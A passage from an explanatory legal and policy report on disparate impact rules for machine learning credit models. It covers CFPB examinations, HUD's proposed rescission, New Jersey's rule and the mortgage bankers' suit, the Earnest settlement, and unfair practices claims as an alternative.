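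The advanced method keeps the original model and uses an adversary to train a second one, which adjusts the original's predictions. Upstart reports large gains in fairness with little loss of accuracy, but it gives no figures, and the monitor did not check the method.

Upstart also proposed a lending program that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, with eligibility based on their neighborhoods. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it or help design it.

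Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, a lender will rarely or never adopt one, and its testing could become "window-dressing". This is a fair criticism of the rule, though nobody has shown that Upstart's testing became this. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, which the monitor did not verify. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) describes the oversight as ending "amid impasse", but all the parties asked regulators to explain which alternatives a lender should adopt.

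### What the CFPB told lenders

Examiners had already been telling lenders how to assess their credit models. The CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024) says the agency began 28 fair lending examinations or targeted reviews in 2023. The agency directed lenders to document the business need for each credit model, set a standard for judging whether the model met that need, test for disparities, and develop a process for considering "a range of less discriminatory models". In a passage quoted by FindKnowDo's *CFPB Highlights Agency Efforts on Fair Lending in 2023*, the agency added that lenders could search for these models by "manual or automated techniques".

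The most detailed account is the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), which does not name the lenders. At credit card companies, examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often and received worse pricing than white applicants. The examiners then used free, publicly available software to look for alternatives to the companies' models, keeping the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most models, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with "comparable predictive performance".

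This suggests that outsiders with access to a lender's data can find plausible alternatives to models in use. But the CFPB did not publish the size of the improvements or the loss of accuracy. It told the companies to search for alternatives themselves, using methods suited to the complexity of their models, and to document why they chose one model over another.

CFPB examiners reviewed car lenders' models, some of which had more than 1,000 features. The lenders kept any feature that seemed to make a model more accurate, without requiring anyone to assess how much it helped. They had identified the features that best predicted protected characteristics but lacked clear business reasons for using them. Examiners told the lenders to review features before adding them to a model and to look for less discriminatory alternatives to the model as a whole. In effect, the CFPB expected lenders to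 justify individual features as well as the score.

Neither document specifies how much accuracy a lender should give up. Each lender had to choose and record its own standard, so one that allowed no loss of accuracy and one that allowed a 5% loss could both have followed the instruction.

### Whether a number would have helped

Some participants in the interview study wanted the CFPB to set a numerical standard. Without one, firms could aim to satisfy examiners instead of reducing disparities. One lawyer's firm often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change. Other firms prepared a memo for examiners that listed a model's features and test results and explained why they had rejected any alternatives. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator saw "a large gap" between a firm showing that it was trying and actually wanting to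 find a better model.

Other participants valued the freedom to choose their own methods. One firm's legal staff approved a broad search that used group data only to compare finished models. Another firm used an adversarial method, which an engineer called "way more impactful" than removing features one at a time. Black and colleagues suggest that an official list of methods might have prevented such experiments.

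That is a good argument against prescribing a search method, but it is less persuasive against a minimum tolerance for lost accuracy. A rule that lenders must consider any alternative within 1% of the current model's profit, for example, would have made it harder to reject every alternative over a trivial difference. Firms could still have accepted a larger loss or invented a better search. But the CFPB would have had to specify how to calculate profit, since lenders could otherwise choose the measure that suited them.

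The three-step test was clear enough for large lenders to organize staff, software and routine procedures around it. But it did not specify which disparities required a search for alternative models, or how much accuracy lenders had to give up to adopt one. Two lenders with the same model and the same alternatives could therefore reach opposite decisions, and examiners might have accepted both.

The January 2025 findings had little time to change this, because they came out on the Friday before President Trump's inauguration, as a lawyer notes in Troutman Pepper Locke's *The FinReg Frontier*. Later that year, before it proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues write that the memo essentially ended the agency's reviews for disparate impact. The CFPB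 could end them without amending any regulation, because examiners have wide discretion over what they review.

The interviews took place before the new rule, so they cannot show how many lenders have since stopped testing. One of the lawyers worked for an institution that ran a full disparate impact analysis on its riskiest models and documented its searches for alternatives. The lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

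## Mortgage law and state law since the federal change

The CFPB's 2026 rule did not change the Fair Housing Act (FHA), so lenders nationwide can still face disparate impact claims over home loans. An applicant refused a car loan or a credit card has to rely on state law to bring such a claim, unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

### Home loans

The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and no agency can undo that by regulation. The Act applies to any loan secured by a home. Consumer Finance Monitor lists first and second mortgages, refinancings and home equity loans, even if the borrower spends the money on something other than housing. A baker who wants a loan for new ovens can therefore bring a claim under the Act if she offers her house as security, but not if she offers only the ovens.

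HUD's regulation, which sets out the three steps for these claims, is less secure. On 14 January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting it and leaving the courts to work out the steps. On 10 August, HUD (2026) reopened the comment period, but only for changes to its rules under Title VI, a 1964 law against race discrimination by recipients of federal money. Williams (2026), in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*, confirms that the August notice proposed nothing further about the FHA. Comments closed on 9 October. HUD had not issued a final rule by early December, so the regulation was still in force.

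HUD has proposed rescinding its discriminatory effects regulation, arguing in part that judges owe it no deference since *Loper Bright*. It also says that case law has changed and that deleting the regulation would not "affect any rights or obligations". State attorneys general objected in February. According to Orrick's *State attorneys general oppose HUD proposal to rescind discriminatory effects standard* (2026), they believe the change would cause confusion and leave state agencies with more enforcement work. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that disparate impact claims will survive but become harder to enforce.

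Deleting the regulation could also hurt lenders. In *Huntington Branch, NAACP v. Town of Huntington* (1988), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, required the defendant to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would serve its purpose. In *MHANY Management v. County of Nassau* (2016), the court shifted this burden to the plaintiff because of HUD's regulation. Without the regulation, plaintiffs could ask the court to return to its older rule. A lender would reply that the 2016 decision is still precedent, and that *Loper Bright* left standing earlier decisions that deferred to agencies.

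For now, mortgage lenders face more legal risk from private plaintiffs and states than from HUD. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that HUD will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. Private plaintiffs have two years to sue under the FHA, compared with five under ECOA.

### Which states allow the claim for other loans

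Consumer Finance Monitor lists New Jersey, Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states where officials may still pursue lenders over discriminatory effects. Their laws differ, and applicants who are denied credit may not be able to bring such a case even where officials can.

In California, state protection against discriminatory effects depends on the type of loan. The state's housing law covers such effects, including in home lending. But in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's general law against discrimination by businesses, requires intent. Someone refused a car loan in Los Angeles might have a stronger claim under ECOA, because the federal appeals court there accepted an ECOA claim without proof of intent in 1982.

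California's legislators have since passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of antidiscrimination laws in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). The bill was not yet law when this was reported on 3 September 2026. More enforcement would help the car loan applicant only if the law being enforced covers unintended effects.

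Two weeks later, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights law in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that the attorneys general promised to keep enforcing federal and state protections. Guidance cannot create a claim that a state's law doesn't already allow, but lenders can take it as a sign of where lawsuits are likely.

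### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey has the most detailed state rule. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), which interprets the state's Law Against Discrimination, took effect on 15 December 2025. The division proposed the rules in June 2024, before the federal retreat, and later changed them substantially. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) lists housing, lending, employment, public accommodations and contracting among the fields they cover.

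According to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), the rules largely codify the three-step framework that the New Jersey Supreme Court already used.

The most important difference between New Jersey's rule and HUD's regulation is who bears the burden of proof on alternatives. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's account that a business in housing or home lending has to prove it had no less discriminatory way to reach the same goal. If neither side offers evidence about other models, a mortgage lender that has justified its score wins under HUD's regulation but loses under New Jersey's rule.

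A lender that uses a boosted-tree model cannot prove that no better model exists, so a court would probably have to accept evidence that the lender seriously searched for one.

The state has applied the rules to automated tools, though its published examples are mostly about hiring. Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025) mentions online job application tools and facial analysis software. According to the association's suit, state officials have said that the provisions on automated tools also apply to lending, and that the rules cover credit history and minimum income requirements.

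The division published answers to common questions in March 2026. *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026) reports that employers are responsible for automated tools they get from vendors. If the division takes the same view of lenders, a bank could not excuse a score's disparate impact by saying it bought the score from another company.

Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026) notes that New Jersey's law covers more protected characteristics than ECOA or the FHA, including sexual orientation. A lender can estimate race from surnames and addresses but has no comparable way to estimate sexual orientation, so the lender may be held responsible for a disparity it could not have measured.

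### The mortgage bankers' suit

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey's attorney general and the director of the Division on Civil Rights in federal court on 3 September 2026. It argues that federal law overrides the rule and that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It asks the court to strike down the whole rule, or at least the parts on housing and home lending.

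One of the association's complaints is that plaintiffs at step one may use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that they need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant. Suppose a lender requires a minimum income that 70% of group A and 50% of group B earn statewide, a ratio of 0.71. Among the lender's applicants, 90% of group A and 86% of group B meet the requirement, a ratio of 0.96. The state figures would make the requirement look far more harmful than the applicant data would.

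The lender's records could also be misleading, since people who know about the requirement may not bother to apply. Jerry Bonner's repair shop lost its claim against South Shore Bank at step one because it relied on arrest rates in the general population. The claim might have got further under New Jersey's rule as the association describes it. General figures would be less useful for challenging a learned score, because a census table shows how many people earn enough to meet an income requirement but not how a model with thousands of features would score them.

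The association relies mainly on the familiar argument that the safest way for lenders to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. It cites a provision that lets a defendant justify a practice by an interest in diversity or in "increasing access for underrepresented or underserved members of a protected class".

The argument that federal law overrides the rule looks weak under ECOA. The statute leaves state credit discrimination laws in force unless they are inconsistent with it, and the CFPB may not find an inconsistency where state law gives applicants greater protection. The association's argument seems stronger under the FHA, which invalidates state laws to the extent that they "require or permit" a discriminatory housing practice. The association can argue that the access provision permits lenders to favor borrowers by race. New Jersey can answer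 that the provision is a defense to disparate impact claims and does not authorize disparate treatment.

New Jersey had already responded to more general objections when it adopted the rule. Ogletree Deakins quotes the division's reply that the rules "codify existing legal rights and precedents", and the attorney general's office said they "do not create additional liability". If so, the association may gain less from winning than it hopes, because plaintiffs could still sue under the statute and cite the state supreme court's decisions, unless the federal court's reasoning undermined those as well.

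Both sides describe New Jersey's rule as unusually broad. The state's attorney general called it the "most comprehensive" of its kind in the country, and *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) quotes the association's lawyers calling it "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". The association also complains about the cost of checking underwriting, pricing and servicing for uneven results. Mortgage lenders already had reason to run such checks under the FHA, so much of that cost is not new. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the suit on 4 September.

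New Jersey's provisions on automated tools could face a separate challenge. Ogletree Deakins notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 asserting federal preemption over AI regulation. But an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, and New Jersey's law applies to paper scorecards as well as machine learning models.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its lending model. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting had violated state consumer protection law and ECOA, which at the time still covered disparate impact under Regulation B.

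The attorney general challenged Earnest's use of the "cohort default rate", the share of a college's former students who default on federal student loans within a few years of starting repayment. Her office alleged that using this rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

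A college's default rate is easier to challenge than most inputs to a learned model. Like Duke Power's diploma requirement, it is a single fact with an obvious link to schooling, and it describes people other than the applicant. Suppose two graduates have the same income, debts and payment history, but 3% of borrowers from one's college default and 12% from the other's. The lender would have to show that this difference still helps predict how these two people will repay after the model accounts for their own records.

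Removing the rate might not remove the disparity, because a model that still receives each applicant's college can learn from past loans which colleges' graduates default more often.

The settlement required Earnest to set up fair lending testing, internal controls and risk assessments for its AI models, and to report to the attorney general. These duties resemble what CFPB examiners had asked of other lenders. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the college default rate had a business justification or whether the immigration rule was lawful. Regulation B allows lenders to consider immigration status for some purposes, so Earnest could have defended the immigration rule on that basis.

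### Unfair practices as an alternative claim

Massachusetts relied partly on a law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices, usually shortened to UDAP. Every state has such a law. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis and colleagues ask whether the ban on unfair practices could do the work of disparate impact. In its federal form, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
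- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Federal agencies tried treating discrimination as an unfair practice and then abandoned the approach. In 2022, the FTC first used its unfairness power against discrimination, in a case against the car dealer Passport. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the FTC Act was not an antidiscrimination law. The CFPB added the same approach to its examination manual that year, but a federal court threw out the change in 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

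The three conditions for unfairness only loosely match the three steps of a disparate impact claim. Substantial injury takes the place of a disparity, but nobody has settled whether it requires a larger gap. A gap too small for a disparate impact claim might even count as unfair if it seriously harmed a few people. A lender also has no separate chance to prove a business justification. It could argue that applicants might have borrowed elsewhere, but someone refused by an opaque model usually cannot tell that the model discriminated, and other lenders may use similar models.

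The clearest difference is in how the tests treat alternatives. Gillis and colleagues read disparate impact as setting a limit on how much accuracy an alternative may lose, whatever the reduction in disparity. They read unfairness as a trade-off, under which an alternative qualifies if

accuracy lost ≤ c × reduction in the approval gap

Here c is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. At 0.25, a model must reduce the gap by at least four points for each point of accuracy it loses. The hypothetical lender's rival model loses 0.12 points of accuracy and reduces the gap by 7.5 points, so it passes easily at all three values. It would also pass a disparate impact test that allowed a loss of one percentage point, but not one that allowed no loss.

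To see where the tests disagree, Gillis and colleagues trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three public datasets: the Adult income data, the German credit data and Boston-area mortgage applications. They compared alternative models with a baseline, allowing an accuracy loss of up to 2% for disparate impact. The table shows some of the alternatives on which the tests disagreed.

| Alternative model | Disparate impact | Unfairness |
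|---|---|---|
| Adult, model B | Passes only the most lenient limit | Passes when c is 0.5 or 1 |
| Adult, model C | Passes the lenient limits | Fails at every value of c |
| German, model C | Fails every limit | Passes at every value of c |
| Mortgages, model B | Passes | Fails at every value of c |
| Mortgages, model C | Fails | Passes at two values of c |

On the Adult data, Model C reduced the gap by only 0.75 points and lost slightly less than one point of accuracy. That loss is within the more lenient disparate impact limits, but the gap shrank too little relative to the loss to pass the unfairness test. On the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap but were 4.5% less accurate. These models can pass the unfairness test, but they exceed a 2% limit on lost accuracy.

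The tests disagree largely because of how Gillis and colleagues defined them. One sets a fixed limit and the other weighs a trade-off, so they will nearly always accept different models. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that other readings are possible, and the difference would narrow if a court adopted the federal employment agency's sliding scale for disparate impact.

A court would also have to decide which benefits count. Gillis and colleagues count only predictive accuracy, but a lender would want to include lower prices and more loans for everyone, which could outweigh almost any harm to one group. The unfairness test is therefore no easier to apply to a credit model than disparate impact. It avoids the dispute over what ECOA means, but a judge must put a value on the harm from discrimination, with fewer precedents to follow.

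Plaintiffs may not be able to bring an unfair practices claim in every state. Seven states exempt most lenders from their unfair practices laws, according to a survey that Gillis and colleagues cite, and Mississippi has made private suits almost impossible. In states with broader laws, an attorney general can often seek penalties and an order to stop a practice. The Dodd-Frank Act also lets state attorneys general enforce the federal ban on unfair practices.

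### One model in every state

Suppose the hypothetical lender uses its machine learning model for every kind of loan in all fifty states. ECOA forbids it to discriminate intentionally, including through proxies, in every state, but the disparate impact rules depend on the type of loan and the state.

| Loan | Federal disparate impact rule | State law that may add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home equity loan | FHA, in every state | New Jersey's rule; other state fair housing laws |
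| Business loan secured by the owner's home | FHA, in every state | The same |
| Car loan, credit card or unsecured loan | None in Regulation B since July 2026; lawsuits dispute what ECOA requires | New Jersey's rule; Massachusetts law; possibly New York, Illinois and California law; unfair practices laws |

The Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that states may enforce their fair lending laws against national banks in court, but may not inspect the banks' records as a federal examiner does. The case began when New York's attorney general asked national banks about possible lending discrimination.

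The lender could use the plaintiffs' rival model only in New Jersey and keep its current model elsewhere. If 500 of its 10,000 applications came from New Jersey, with the same mix of applicants, the switch would cost about $300 in profit instead of $6,000. But a mortgage applicant refused in Pennsylvania could then cite the New Jersey model when she had to offer a less discriminatory alternative under the FHA. The lender would have difficulty arguing that the alternative was hypothetical, because it would already be using it in New Jersey.

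The rival model would not guarantee that the lender avoids liability in New Jersey either. A gap of 10.5 points would remain, which would be just short of statistical significance with 100 applicants from group B and 400 from group A (z is about 1.9). On the association's reading of the rule, plaintiffs could still use that gap at step one, and a mortgage lender would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done better.

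If the lender wants to keep a single model, it should therefore plan for both the FHA and New Jersey's rule by continuing the testing, documentation and search for alternatives that CFPB examiners used to expect. It could lawfully do less for car loans in a state without a disparate impact law, but a score also used for mortgages has to withstand an FHA claim. A company that makes only car loans or issues only credit cards has more freedom, although a single model for all states would still have to satisfy New Jersey's law.
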